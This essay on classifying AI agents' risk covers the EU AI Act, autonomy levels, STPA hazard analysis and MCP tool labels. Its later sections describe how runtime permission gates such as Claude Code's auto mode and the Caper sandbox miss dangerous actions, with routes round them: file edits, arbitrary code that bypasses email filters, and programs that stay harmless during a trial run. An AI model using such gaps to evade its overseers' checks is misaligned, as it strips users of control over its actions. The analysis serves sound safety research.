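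The analogy with cars is weakened by a difference in regulation: Britain requires a self-driving car to have official authorisation before it goes on the road, but agents need no similar approval. There was also little evidence of how well the law works when Soder and colleagues wrote their brief, because self-driving cars were not yet in use on British roads.

The law on self-driving cars also depends on a short list of functions. Users are not liable when they cannot control the steering, accelerating or braking. Soder and colleagues ask whether anyone can define similar parameters for an AI agent, but don't answer. Until someone defines them, it will be hard to say whether the user of a particular agent was "in charge". So even this whole-system scheme seems to need something like a list of critical functions.

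### Intended use in the EU AI Act

The European Union has no separate framework for AI agents. In *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), Raji and Bashir found only one formal framework specifically for them, Singapore's. The EU therefore regulates agents under its general AI law, the AI Act, which mostly ignores autonomy levels and classifies systems by intended purpose. A system's intended purpose is the use that its provider, usually the company that develops and sells it, describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

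A system can become high-risk in two ways. Under Article 6(2), it is high-risk if its intended purpose is on a list in Annex III, which covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, such as credit and public benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- courts and elections

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift, that falls under certain EU safety laws and needs an independent safety assessment. An AI system that is itself such a product is also high-risk. The duties of providers of high-risk systems include risk management, data governance and human oversight.

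Tool ratings don't capture how an agent's risk depends on its intended use. The calendar agent is not high-risk when it arranges office meetings. An agent with the same three tools would be high-risk if an employer used it to decide which job applicants to invite for interviews, because Annex III includes filtering job applications.

The Act still relies on functions in its detailed definitions. As adopted in 2024, it defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers health, safety or property. This is close to how safety engineers define a critical function.

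Article 6(3) then exempts some systems whose purpose is on the Annex III list, provided that they pose no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A system may qualify if it does one of the following:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it.
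- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

An agent that books interviews with applicants a recruiter has already chosen probably qualifies for the exemption for narrow procedural tasks. If it chooses the applicants itself, it no longer qualifies. The ICRC's test for weapons makes a similar distinction. The exemptions never apply to systems that profile people, and a provider that relies on an exemption must document its reasoning.

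A developer might try to exploit these exemptions by dividing the work among agents. One could collect the applications, another score them, and a third email the rejections, and the developer could argue that each has only a narrow task. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, cover interconnected and agentic systems that coordinate linked actions, if those actions serve a high-risk purpose. The developer would then have to assess the three agents together.

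Another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, points out that the guidelines will not be binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but it expects national authorities to follow the guidelines. The compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission took comments until 23 July and said it would adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. They will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to safety components and other regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to AiActs' *Instant EU AI Act Compliance Tool*. The amendment did not change the content of the duties for Annex III systems or delay the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, which has applied since August 2026 (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*,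 2026).

One weakness of classifying agents by intended use is that a list of high-risk uses can miss dangerous ones. An agent that manages hospital appointments could injure patients, but ordinary appointment booking is probably not on the EU AI Act's Annex III list, which includes emergency triage and eligibility for public healthcare.

The other weakness is that a general-purpose agent may have no single intended use. Soder and colleagues note that use-based rules work well for systems confined to one domain and less well for those that move between domains. The Act partly addresses this by giving the provider's duties to anyone who changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one. But a manager could do that by asking an AI office assistant to pick the best five of 80 applicants, without realising that this had legal significance.

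### Why the Defense Science Board rejected levels

The US military has more experience with autonomy levels than anyone who builds AI agents. A Department of Defense roadmap from 2011 divided unmanned systems into four levels, which Hayir describes in *Defining Weapon Systems with Autonomy*:

1. **Human operated:** a person makes all the decisions.
2. **Human delegated:** the machine performs some functions by itself when a person switches them on.
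3. **Human supervised:** the machine can start actions without specific instructions, within the tasks that people have permitted.
4. **Fully autonomous:** the machine takes a goal from a person and does everything needed to reach it, though people can still intervene in an emergency.

Hayir objects that the functions of one weapon often belong at different levels. The Reaper's landing and targeting are an example.

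*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, had already reached a similar conclusion. It reviewed many of the Defense Department's studies of autonomy levels, found them "not particularly helpful to the autonomy design process", and recommended abandoning levels altogether. People and computers share many functions during a mission, often several at once, and the division of work changes as the mission goes on, so a system can be at more than one level at the same time.

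According to the Board, much of the confusion came from misreading the engineer Thomas Sheridan. His early work for NASA provided a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were sharing the work at a given moment. Military planners instead treated the levels as milestones to reach, which drew attention to the machine and away from how people would work with it. The resulting designs were brittle, and the services had to assign extra staff to compensate.

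The Board proposed that designers, instead of using levels, state explicitly which decisions the computer makes and which a person makes. They would do this for each phase of a mission and each kind of user, from the vehicle's operator to the mission commander, and examine the trade-offs. For instance, a system that follows its plan very efficiently may be slow to detect that the plan no longer makes sense.

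Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military robotics, took the argument further in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, published by War on the Rocks. Like SIPRI, he distinguishes three senses of autonomy: human control, complexity and function. A mine and a toaster both use simple mechanical switches and work without supervision once set. The mine is far more dangerous because of what it does, and no scale of control or complexity would show that difference.

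This is good evidence that one level rarely describes a complicated machine well, but weaker evidence against using levels in law. The Board was advising on design, and it wanted the military to use more autonomy, partly because it thought talk of levels encouraged exaggerated fears of uncontrolled machines. It did not consider whether a label might help a court assign blame or a hospital compare products.

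### Setting levels for each task

Defenders of autonomy levels can reply that a system doesn't need a single level. Carmakers already apply the SAE's driving levels to individual features rather than to whole cars. Feng and colleagues' Level 4 allows similar detail, since users can specify in advance which actions need their approval.

Separate levels for the calendar agent in Doshi and colleagues' example would look like this. The severity grades are those given above for its tools in an ordinary office.

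| Function | User's role | Level | Severity of the worst credible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the calendar | Observer | 5 | Marginal |
| Moving a meeting | Approver | 4 | Marginal |
| Sending an email | Observer | 5 | Critical |

This is clearly better than "Level 4" because it shows that nobody checks the emails. But it is almost a function-by-function classification. The levels serve roughly the same purpose as the control categories in the military's software matrix. Only the last column, which is not part of any autonomy scale, shows that the unchecked emails matter more than the unchecked reading.

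Going back to one label would not avoid this. If the regulator gave the agent the highest level in the table, that would be Level 5, but so would the label for an agent that read the calendar unsupervised and asked before doing anything else. To get a more informative label, the regulator would have to use the level of the most harmful function, which requires ranking the functions by harm first.

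The two views are therefore closer than they appear on how to control individual actions. But a company can't register, insure or recall a tool call, so a law that assigns duties has to name a system and someone responsible for it. Intended use is also a property of the whole system, and it can change how serious each of the agent's mistakes would be. It seems best to use the whole-system label to decide who has duties and how strict they are, and the critical functions to decide where to put the controls.

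Planning is the one part of the risk that a list of functions handles badly. A regulator could add "planning" to the list, as Khoo and colleagues do in their list of capabilities, but software could not block a bad plan at any single call. Developers have to watch the agent work through long tasks. Suppose the calendar agent finds that one colleague always agrees to move her meetings, and over several weeks it resolves nearly every conflict by moving hers. The user approves each change, and each is harmless on its own. Neither the score for `update_event` nor the agent's autonomy level would reveal the problem.

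## The systems-theoretic view: look for hazards in interactions

The agent that always moves the same colleague's meetings makes no mistake in any single call, and its user approves every change. On the systems-theoretic view, many serious accidents happen in a similar way. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who has developed STPA since 2004, argues that safety depends on how the parts of a system interact, including the people who run it. If she is right, a list of critical functions will miss accidents in which every function works as intended.

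### Accidents in which no part fails

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. The spacecraft's software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected through sensors on the landing legs. Those sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded in flight. This was normal, but the software requirements omitted it, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running at that point. The software engineers had it start early to even out the load on the processor, so it registered the false signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

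The legs, the sensors and the software all worked as specified. An engineer who asked only how each could fail would have had no reason to examine how they interacted.

A less tragic example comes from Washington state, where a car rental company installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the devices disabled them during the crossing, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

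Engineers usually analyze a complicated system by studying its parts separately and combining the results. This works for weight, because the weights of the parts add up. Leveson and Thomas argue that it works for safety only if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as they do together, and have no feedback loops. An AI agent doesn't meet these conditions, because the result of every tool call goes back to the model and can affect everything the agent does afterwards.

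The `send_email` tool got the strictest score in the function-by-function analysis because an email could reveal a medical appointment. But that can happen only if the agent has also read the calendar, so whoever scores `send_email` has to consider `list_events` too. This is easy with three tools but harder with forty, which make 780 pairs, and some harmful sequences involve more than two tools.

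A list of functions also leaves out functions that nobody built. Thomas (2024) points out that breaking a system down into functions does not help engineers notice a missing function, or one that is unsafe as designed. The calendar agent has no function that determines which details each recipient may see, and someone reading its tool list would not be alerted to the gap.

There is some evidence that faults in agents cross the boundaries between components. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) collected 13,602 closed issues and merged code changes from 40 widely used software repositories, examined 385 faults by hand, and found that failures rarely stayed within one component. Developers had already dealt with these bugs, though, so the finding is more about how faults spread than about how people get hurt.

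### How STPA works

An STPA has four steps. Applied to the calendar agent, they might go like this:

1. The analysts ask the people with a stake in the agent which losses they want to prevent. A loss can be anything they find unacceptable, including a leak of private information. The analysts then identify hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst circumstances. One hazard is that the agent's messages contain private information. Inverting it gives a constraint: the agent's messages must not contain private information.
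2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what directs whom. The user directs the agent through goals and approvals, and the agent directs the calendar and the mail service through tool calls. Arrows in the opposite direction show feedback.
3. They go through every control action, meaning every command in the diagram, and work out when it would cause a hazard.
4. They write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might give an unsafe command, or why a safe command might have no effect. The scenarios lead to further, more specific constraints.

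Sometimes the diagram alone shows a flaw. In the medical appointment case, the diagram would have no arrow returning the draft email to the user.

For the third step, Thomas (2013) lists four kinds of unsafe control action. This table applies them to the emails that the agent sends about a moved meeting:

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| No command when safety requires one | The agent moves a client meeting and tells nobody, so the client turns up to an empty room |
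| An unsafe command | The email gives the medical appointment as the reason for the change |
| A command that comes too early or too late | The agent announces the new time before the user has agreed to it |
| A command that stops too soon or goes on too long | The agent emails three of the five participants and stops |

The first row is easy to overlook when listing risky tools, because the danger comes from the agent not using one. A safeguard can cause harm in the same way. Requiring the user's approval for every email would prevent the disclosure, but if the user is already at the doctor's when the request arrives, the client may never hear about the new time.

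Functional hazard analysis covers similar malfunctions, but in STPA the unsafe command may be exactly what the designers specified.

The disclosure in the second row could have several causes. The model may treat the appointment's title as a helpful explanation, or the calendar may have no way to mark an entry as private. The user may also have assumed that the agent would mention only the new time. Leveson and Thomas use the term "process model" for a controller's beliefs about what it controls, and many of their loss scenarios come from a process model that does not match reality.

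### Two requirements for the calendar agent

Doshi and colleagues use a shorter version of STPA. They list the people whom the agent affects, what each of them values, and how the agent could cause its loss. The user values privacy, for example, and the other participants value timely news of changes. After deciding which losses matter enough to address, they arrive at two requirements:

- Notification emails may include only essential details of the event. They must not include private information, such as personal reasons for the change, unless the user explicitly authorises it.
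- Whenever the agent updates an event, it must promptly notify all the other attendees.

Software cannot check words like "essential" and "promptly", so Doshi and colleagues turn each requirement into a formal specification. Under the privacy specification, an event's details are off-limits to everyone who is not attending, anything derived from them is off-limits to at least the same people, and no email may contain information that is off-limits to its recipient. The notification specification requires one `send_email` call to every attendee directly after each `update_event` call.

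Software outside the model would intercept every tool call and enforce these specifications through four tiers of rules:

| Tier | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Refuses the action | Private data may not flow into `send_email` |
| Mustlist | Requires the action | After each update, every attendee must get one email |
| Allowlist | Lets the action through without asking | The first email to each attendee after an update |
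| Confirmation | Asks the user | Including private information in an email |

Doshi and colleagues suggest one conservative option, which is to block `send_email` once the agent has called `list_events`, so that no event details can get into an email. But the agent has to read the calendar to find a conflict, so under this rule it could move a meeting and then be unable to tell anyone, which would violate the notification requirement. Their more flexible options, such as hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email, seem more practical.

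Read literally, the privacy specification would stop the agent from telling colleagues the new meeting time. The agent moves the meeting because of the medical appointment, so the new time is derived from private information. The user would have to let the agent share it, perhaps with the same click that approves 3 p.m.

### What the formal check shows

Doshi and colleagues checked their approach in Alloy, a language for describing systems in formal logic. Their model includes the tools, the messages, the steps of an agent's run, and labels for how confidential and trustworthy each piece of data is. It defines a leak as private data reaching a tool that is not authorised to have it. The Alloy Analyzer, which comes with the language, went through every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length.

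The analyzer quickly found sequences that leaked private data into an external email when there were no policies, but found none once the policies and confirmations were in place. It still found harmless sequences, such as creating an event, moving it and emailing the participants, so the safeguards did not prevent leaks simply by stopping the agent from doing anything.

The check therefore shows that no sequence within the length limit leaks private data in the formal model. In one respect this is better than testing, which only samples what an agent might do. But the check did not involve a language model, and it does not cover longer sequences or a deployed agent.

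It also depends on the labels being correct. If the medical appointment is labelled "public", the software will let its title through. Doshi and colleagues propose an "unsure" label for personal information, which would trigger a confirmation, but someone or something still has to recognise that a title might be sensitive. They had not yet built the software that would intercept a real agent's calls. They planned to measure later how many risky interactions it covers and how much its notifications tire users.

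### Other uses on AI systems

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) analyses a hypothetical AI company that uses an agent for its own research and wants to prevent it from sending confidential code outside the company. The analysis starts from 18 hazards and traces one of them through to loss scenarios. In one scenario, the team responsible for shutting down the agent hesitates because an urgent project depends on it. A classification of the agent's tools would not include this team.

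Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found such causes. He worked from a published sketch of the safeguards rather than a real company's system, and he recommends trying STPA on a real one.

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, studied language models that carry out STPA themselves. Their tool creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and kind of unsafe action. The model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply, so it can't skip any, though it can still answer badly. The researchers tested five models on an automatic emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller. The average number of unsafe control actions identified per system ranged from 45 to 183, depending on the model.

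They also applied STPA to the tool itself, an exercise they call "meta-STPA", and derived 29 principles. Of these, 21 concern how to write an analysis, and eight concern the system around the model, such as logging every call. A strong pair of models then analysed the tool, and their analyses touched on 18 of the 21 principles and all eight of the others. A weaker pair's analyses touched on 12 of the 21 and three of the eight.

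The counts come from a keyword search, so they measure whether the topics came up, not whether the analyses were good. The result is also less impressive because the models had the principles in their instructions. But copying cannot fully explain it, because the weaker pair covered more of the eight without those instructions (4.7 on average over three runs) than with them (3).

Tetteh and colleagues wrote 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes such as invented citations. Adding the 21 principles to the instructions raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. These results come from a tool that writes safety analyses, so they are only indirect evidence about agents that send emails or spend money.

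Other researchers have adapted an older method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list how each component could fail and what would follow. The version in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), called AI-FMEA, covers faulty tools and plans as well as communication failures and emergent collective behaviour among several agents. It links each kind of failure to its causes, warning signs and controls. Engineers can also use it to list failures that arise from interactions, but only those someone has thought of.

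### Do analysts find more hazards with STPA?

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison with traditional methods, their method, STPA, found all the accident causes the others found and many more, at a much lower cost. Because they developed and teach STPA, independent comparisons are especially valuable.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, had 21 students look for software safety requirements in three systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students worked in three groups, each using STPA on one system, FMEA on another and fault tree analysis on the third. Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it.

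| Method | Share of all requirements | Share of requirement types | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23.1% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA did best on both measures of effectiveness. But the methods' shares of all requirements add up to 100 percent, so they seem to measure how much of the combined output each method produced, not how many of the real hazards it found. STPA also took the longest, contrary to the claim about cost. Measured per minute, its lead over FMEA shrinks from 36 percent to about 10 percent. The students had little experience with safety analysis, and experts might work faster.

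Functional hazard analysis, which is not among these methods, is closer to a list of critical functions. The best-known comparison of it with STPA uses ARP 4761, the earlier edition of the aviation guidelines. Leveson and her colleagues used STPA to reanalyse the guidelines' own worked example, an aircraft's wheel brakes. According to Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, STPA identified hazards that the ARP 4761 process had omitted, particularly those involving software, human factors and operations. Fleming, Thomas and Leveson (2015), in *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes*, similarly argue that the ARP 4761 process has limited effectiveness for complex modern aircraft.

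Ladkin (2014), in *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, replied to a critic who had pointed out that the comparison only reran one example. Ladkin considered this a standard way to compare methods and agreed that engineers need something better than the traditional ones, but he was wary of overgeneralising. His caution seems right. The example is meant to teach the process, so it may be less thorough than a real assessment, and the second team already knew what the first had found. Both comparisons also concern physical machines, so they are weak evidence about AI agents.

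### Cost and scope

STPA takes skilled labour, but Mylius argues that someone who already works in system safety can learn it within a few weeks, and that analysts can start with the worst losses and reuse much of their work. He cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a system. Google could probably have prevented at least four major incidents if it had known about these defects earlier.

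This analysis is a small expense for Google but a large one for a five-person office that wants a calendar agent. The agent's vendor could do the analysis once for all its customers, but it would not know who can add events to each customer's calendar or what information each employee should not see.

An STPA also needs a system with a defined purpose. Doshi and colleagues deliberately limit themselves to agents with one task, because it is hard to state precise safety requirements for a general-purpose agent. *ARGOS* (2026) describes a similar problem for robots, where a fixed list of functions, such as "navigate" and "lift", cannot cover the behaviour that users' open-ended instructions produce. STPA starts from losses instead of functions, but its third step still requires a list of commands, which cannot be complete for an agent that can run any code it writes.

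Defenders of STPA can partly answer this by noting that losses and hazards describe the whole system, so "private information reaches people who should not have it" remains a hazard whatever task the agent is doing. Analysts can write down losses and hazards for a general-purpose agent, but they can't finish the later steps, which lead to rules as specific as "one email to every attendee".

### Consistency and risk classes

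Results can vary with the analyst. The models that Tetteh and colleagues tested differed fourfold in how many unsafe control actions they found, even though they all used the same tool on the same systems. Human analysts may differ more or less. Some of the disagreement between models is only about wording, since measured agreement rose by 43 to 61 percentage points when the researchers matched items by meaning instead of shared words. Mylius adds that expert judgement may be the best method available when there is little past data and the possible harm is severe. This is a good reason for a company to use STPA, but a regulator also needs two assessors to reach similar answers about the same agent.

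The more basic objection is that STPA produces constraints, while a regulator who wants to classify agents needs a risk class. The hazard analysis that carmakers use ends in a grade, and FMEA can end in a number that combines severity, likelihood and the chance of detection, but STPA has no such final step. As *RL-STPA* (2026) notes, it is a worst-case analysis, so it does not estimate how likely the worst case is. Counting unsafe control actions would not help either, because an analyst who found 183 in one agent may simply have been more thorough than an analyst who found 45 in another.

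Leveson and Thomas point out that analysts can trace every result to one or more losses, which stakeholders can rank. A regulator could therefore grade an agent by the worst loss in its analysis, but almost any agent that reads private data and sends emails would get the same grade, regardless of its safeguards.

The two methods might work better in sequence. A list of critical functions is easy enough to apply to every agent, and only agents that perform one of them, such as spending money or writing to people on a user's behalf, would need an STPA. The constraints from that analysis would become the conditions for using the agent. But an agent whose tools all look harmless on their own would never get the STPA that could reveal a danger in their combination.

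## Can an agent's critical functions be listed in advance?

A list of critical functions can screen agents only if someone writes it before the agents do any damage. Writing such a list is harder for agents than it was for weapons, because developers and users keep giving agents new tools, and some of those tools have no particular function.

### One tool that contains the others

Suppose the calendar agent's vendor adds a fourth tool, `run_code`, which runs any program the model writes. The vendor wants it for working out time zones, and the agent may hardly ever use it for anything else. But if the programs can reach the internet and the user's saved passwords, the same tool can also:

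- delete last year's calendar
- pay for a meeting room with the company card
- publish the user's appointments on a web page
- give an outsider access to the mailbox
- send email straight through the mail server, without calling `send_email`

The last of these is especially problematic because it bypasses controls the vendor already has. A filter on `send_email`, or a cap of 20 messages a day, doesn't affect messages sent by another route.

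The tool `run_code` runs whatever code the agent writes, so neither classification works well. If a regulator classifies it as critical, the user has to approve even a time-zone calculation, but otherwise the agent can charge the company card up to its limit without approval. MCP's four annotations for describing a tool's behavior don't help, because an honest developer would have to choose the highest-risk value for each.

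Browsers raise the same problem. A click may turn a page or buy a flight, and the tool call for either might contain only a pair of screen coordinates. NIST calls tools like code execution "plausibly unlimited" and notes that many developers restrict them in practice.

### What tools agents have

General-purpose tools would matter little if agents rarely had them. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study for the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers 177,436 public MCP tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted the tools by what they let an agent do and by whether they reach one limited environment, such as a ticket shop, or an open-ended one, such as the whole web.

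| Kind of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Reads data | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasons about data | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Acts on something outside the agent | 36.0% | 64.8% |
| General-purpose (overlaps with the rows above) | 14.3% | 45.4% |

About six in seven published tools are narrow, so a list of functions could cover most of what developers build. But general-purpose tools are the hardest to classify, and people download them far more often on average. Their share of downloads rose from 41 to 50 percent over the period, and 94 percent of downloads of general-purpose servers were of servers that can act, and so could do harm.

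These figures are rough. Downloads don't measure how often a tool is called, only about a fifth of the servers had download data, and companies' private tools aren't included. Stein warns that the data may mostly show what developers try out. The "general-purpose" category is also imprecise. Six experts checked the model's labels for it and agreed with 72 percent of them, which is only fair agreement after correcting for chance. They agreed more often, 81 percent of the time, on whether a tool reads, reasons or acts.

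One solution is to remove the general-purpose tools. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) describes a test environment that replaces the browser, the command line and the code interpreter with more than 18,000 narrow tools, and the agent has to search for the ones it needs. Each tool has a fairly definite function, so a regulator could in principle classify them all. But someone would have to label every tool, and the agent could only do things that someone has built a tool for.

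### How reliable the labels are

The developer of a tool usually writes its label, often with an AI's help. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 62 percent of the MCP servers created in February 2026, up from 6 percent in January 2025.

Many tools have no label. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found annotations on only 325 of 1,856 tools. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) covered 98,291 tools on servers in the official MCP registry and found at least one annotation on 74 percent. But a single publisher with a uniform template supplied 45 percent of those tools, and without it the figure falls to 53 percent. More than half of all the tools carried a read-only label, which makes a label for whether they are destructive unnecessary. 12.9 percent of all the tools had a meaningful label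 of that second kind.

Descriptions can also be wrong. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used a language model to compare the descriptions of 19,200 tools with their code. About 10 percent of the tools did not match their descriptions, and another 11 percent had no description. One tool was described as providing weather forecasts but looked up exchange rates.

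The most common fault was that the tool could do less than its developer had promised, which is harmless for classification. About a quarter of the mismatches, or 2.5 percent of all tools, were mainly undeclared side effects, such as changing files or sending data elsewhere. At that rate, an agent with forty tools would have, on average, about one with undeclared side effects. The faults cluster on certain servers, so some agents would have several such tools and many would have none.

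A tool's name and description are a poor substitute for reading its code. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that flagged possibly destructive tools by the verbs in their names, their annotations, their descriptions and any confirmation step. When they listed every tool in 40 of the projects they had sampled, they found that the program had missed 83 percent of the destructive ones. They built it to draw a sample, not to protect anyone, and a better program would miss fewer. But a regulator classifying tools from a registry's catalogue would have much the same information.

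Developers have a reason to prefer the safer label, because applications may then interrupt the user less. Shi and colleagues note that some developers may deliberately word a description to make a tool look safer, though they can't tell from their results who did so deliberately and who was careless. The makers of agents would have the same incentive. If a rule covered "sending" email, a vendor could market an agent that only "queues" messages, which the mail service then sends automatically. Governments argued over "identify" and "select" in the weapons talks partly because such words determine whose products the rules cover.

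Doshi and colleagues suggest that companies limit their agents to tools from trusted vendors or have someone certify the labels first. They also suggest that software might eventually check some labels against the code, which already looks feasible. When Shi's team checked 400 of their program's results by hand, only 13 were wrong. But a tool could still gain abilities after certification that its label doesn't cover, as MCAS did after it was rated.

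### Judging each call as it happens

If nobody can tell from a tool's name what a call will do, software can look at the call itself. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" that works this way. As described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it has three tiers:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run without a check.
2. So do edits to files inside the user's project.
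3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a second language model that sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It makes a quick yes-or-no judgement and reasons at length only about calls that fail it.

Auto mode also ignores any user rule that would let the agent run arbitrary code. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line in June 2026 had written a rule that lets shell commands run without approval. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43 percent allowed interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. These users had in effect written their own lists of safe functions, and most of those lists allowed almost any command.

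By November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Its measured error rates vary greatly. Anthropic tested it on employees' real tool calls, on artificial attempts to leak data, and on dangerous commands planted in a coding study. Anthropic also strengthened it after the safety company Apollo Research attacked it with synthetic cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on deliberately ambiguous tasks, and besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises the results.

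| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' real use | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Artificial data leaks | 5.7% of 1,000 | Not reported |
| Planted commands | 11% of 1,053 | Not reported |
| Apollo's attacks, after strengthening | 7% | Not reported |
| Ambiguous tasks | 81% of 142 | 19.8% of 111 |

The first row is the closest to ordinary use, but it includes only 52 dangerous actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 10 and 30 percent. The last row comes from tasks that put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so it shows how the classifier performs on the hardest cases rather than in ordinary use.

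How the classifier failed matters more for the argument than the rates do. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the deletion or other dangerous change but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. "Clean up the PR", for example, is not permission to overwrite a project's history. Recognising a critical function seems to have been easier than judging whether the user had authorised it.

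In the ambiguous tasks, 93 of the 253 actions that changed something were file edits, which belong to the second tier and, according to besthub.dev, never reached the classifier. Some of these edits were unsafe, because an agent can often do by editing a file what it would otherwise do with a command. Anthropic had listed file edits as safe based on the tool involved, so its list had the same flaw as any other list of tools.

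### Watching effects instead of reading commands

Even a careful reader can't always tell what a command will do. Programmers often type `make clean` to delete temporary files, but what it deletes depends on a separate file in the project. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the command removes temporary files in one project and the source code in another.

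The Caper system first runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace with no network connection. It records which files change, which secrets the program reads and which outside addresses the program tries to contact. A language model compares this record with the user's request, and Caper then either keeps the changes or restores the workspace.

Wu's team built 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool destroys a file, and paired each with a "safe twin" that has the same request and command but a harmless tool. An approver that reads only the request and command cannot tell the two apart.

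| Approver | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's model, reading the dialogue only | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same model, also predicting the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Caper, observing the effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without observed effects, the model could prevent harm only by also blocking most of the harmless commands. The comparison with auto mode is somewhat unfair, since the tasks hide the danger where auto mode doesn't check. But Caper also did best on a broader set of 682 tasks that another team had designed. With Caper, 6.7 percent of those tasks ended in harm, compared with at least 14.8 percent with each of the six rival systems.

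Caper would suit `run_code` better than `send_email`. A trial run can show that a program tried to contact the mail server, but if the program needs the server's answer before it continues, the trial would show only its first step. An attacker could also write a program that does nothing harmful during the trial, and Wu and colleagues did not test against attackers who adapt in this way.

### Tools that agents write, and agents that they call

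An agent that can run code can also write its own tools. The calendar agent might save a program as `tidy_calendar` and run it every Friday. No registry would list the program, and its name would reveal little about what it does. Stein concedes that monitoring public tools will stop being useful if agents start building tools as they need them. Auto mode judges the program the agent wrote rather than the short command that starts it, which works as long as the program is available to read.

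Calling another agent is harder to classify. If the calendar agent can ask a travel agent for help, one tool call could lead to anything the travel agent can do, including spending money. Anthropic also points out that the second agent gets its instructions from the first. If a classifier checks only the second agent, those instructions look like a user's, so everything seems authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over and checks again when the results come back. The second check only attaches a warning, and by then an email may have gone out. When the other agent belongs to a different company, the user may not be able to find out what tools it has.

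### Defining functions by their effects

The best way to list critical functions in advance is to list effects rather than tools. A regulator could count spending money, deleting data, disclosing private information, publishing something and granting someone access as critical functions, whatever tool the agent uses, and treat any unclassified action as critical. `run_code` would then not need its own class, because each program it runs would be classified by its effects. A program that pays for a room would be critical because it spends money, just as a dedicated payment tool does, but a program that only converts time zones would not be.

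Listing functions by their effects is closer to what the ICRC did. It listed selecting and attacking targets rather than missiles and mines, so its list still applies when a new weapon is invented. Effects also leave less room for creative wording, because the recipient ends up reading an email whether the agent "sends" or "queues" it.

People seem able to apply such definitions fairly consistently. Yao and colleagues counted a tool as destructive if it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Two language models from different companies, working separately with access to the code, agreed on 89 percent of tools. Two people then labelled a sample of 60 tools without seeing the models' answers, and agreed with the final labels on 51 of the 56 they felt sure about. In all five disagreements, the models had been more cautious than the people.

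But five effects are not enough. Wu's team tested Caper on 682 tasks, of which 126 involve tampering with code and 64 involve planting something that will run later. Neither group fits well under spending, deleting, disclosing, publishing or granting access. Auto mode has more than twenty default rules, mostly about effects, including rules on switching off logs and skipping safety checks. Anthropic says of its list of overly broad permissions that "any list will inevitably be incomplete", and there is no obvious reason a list of effects would be different. But it should grow much more slowly than a list of tools, because new software appears far more often than new kinds of harm from software.

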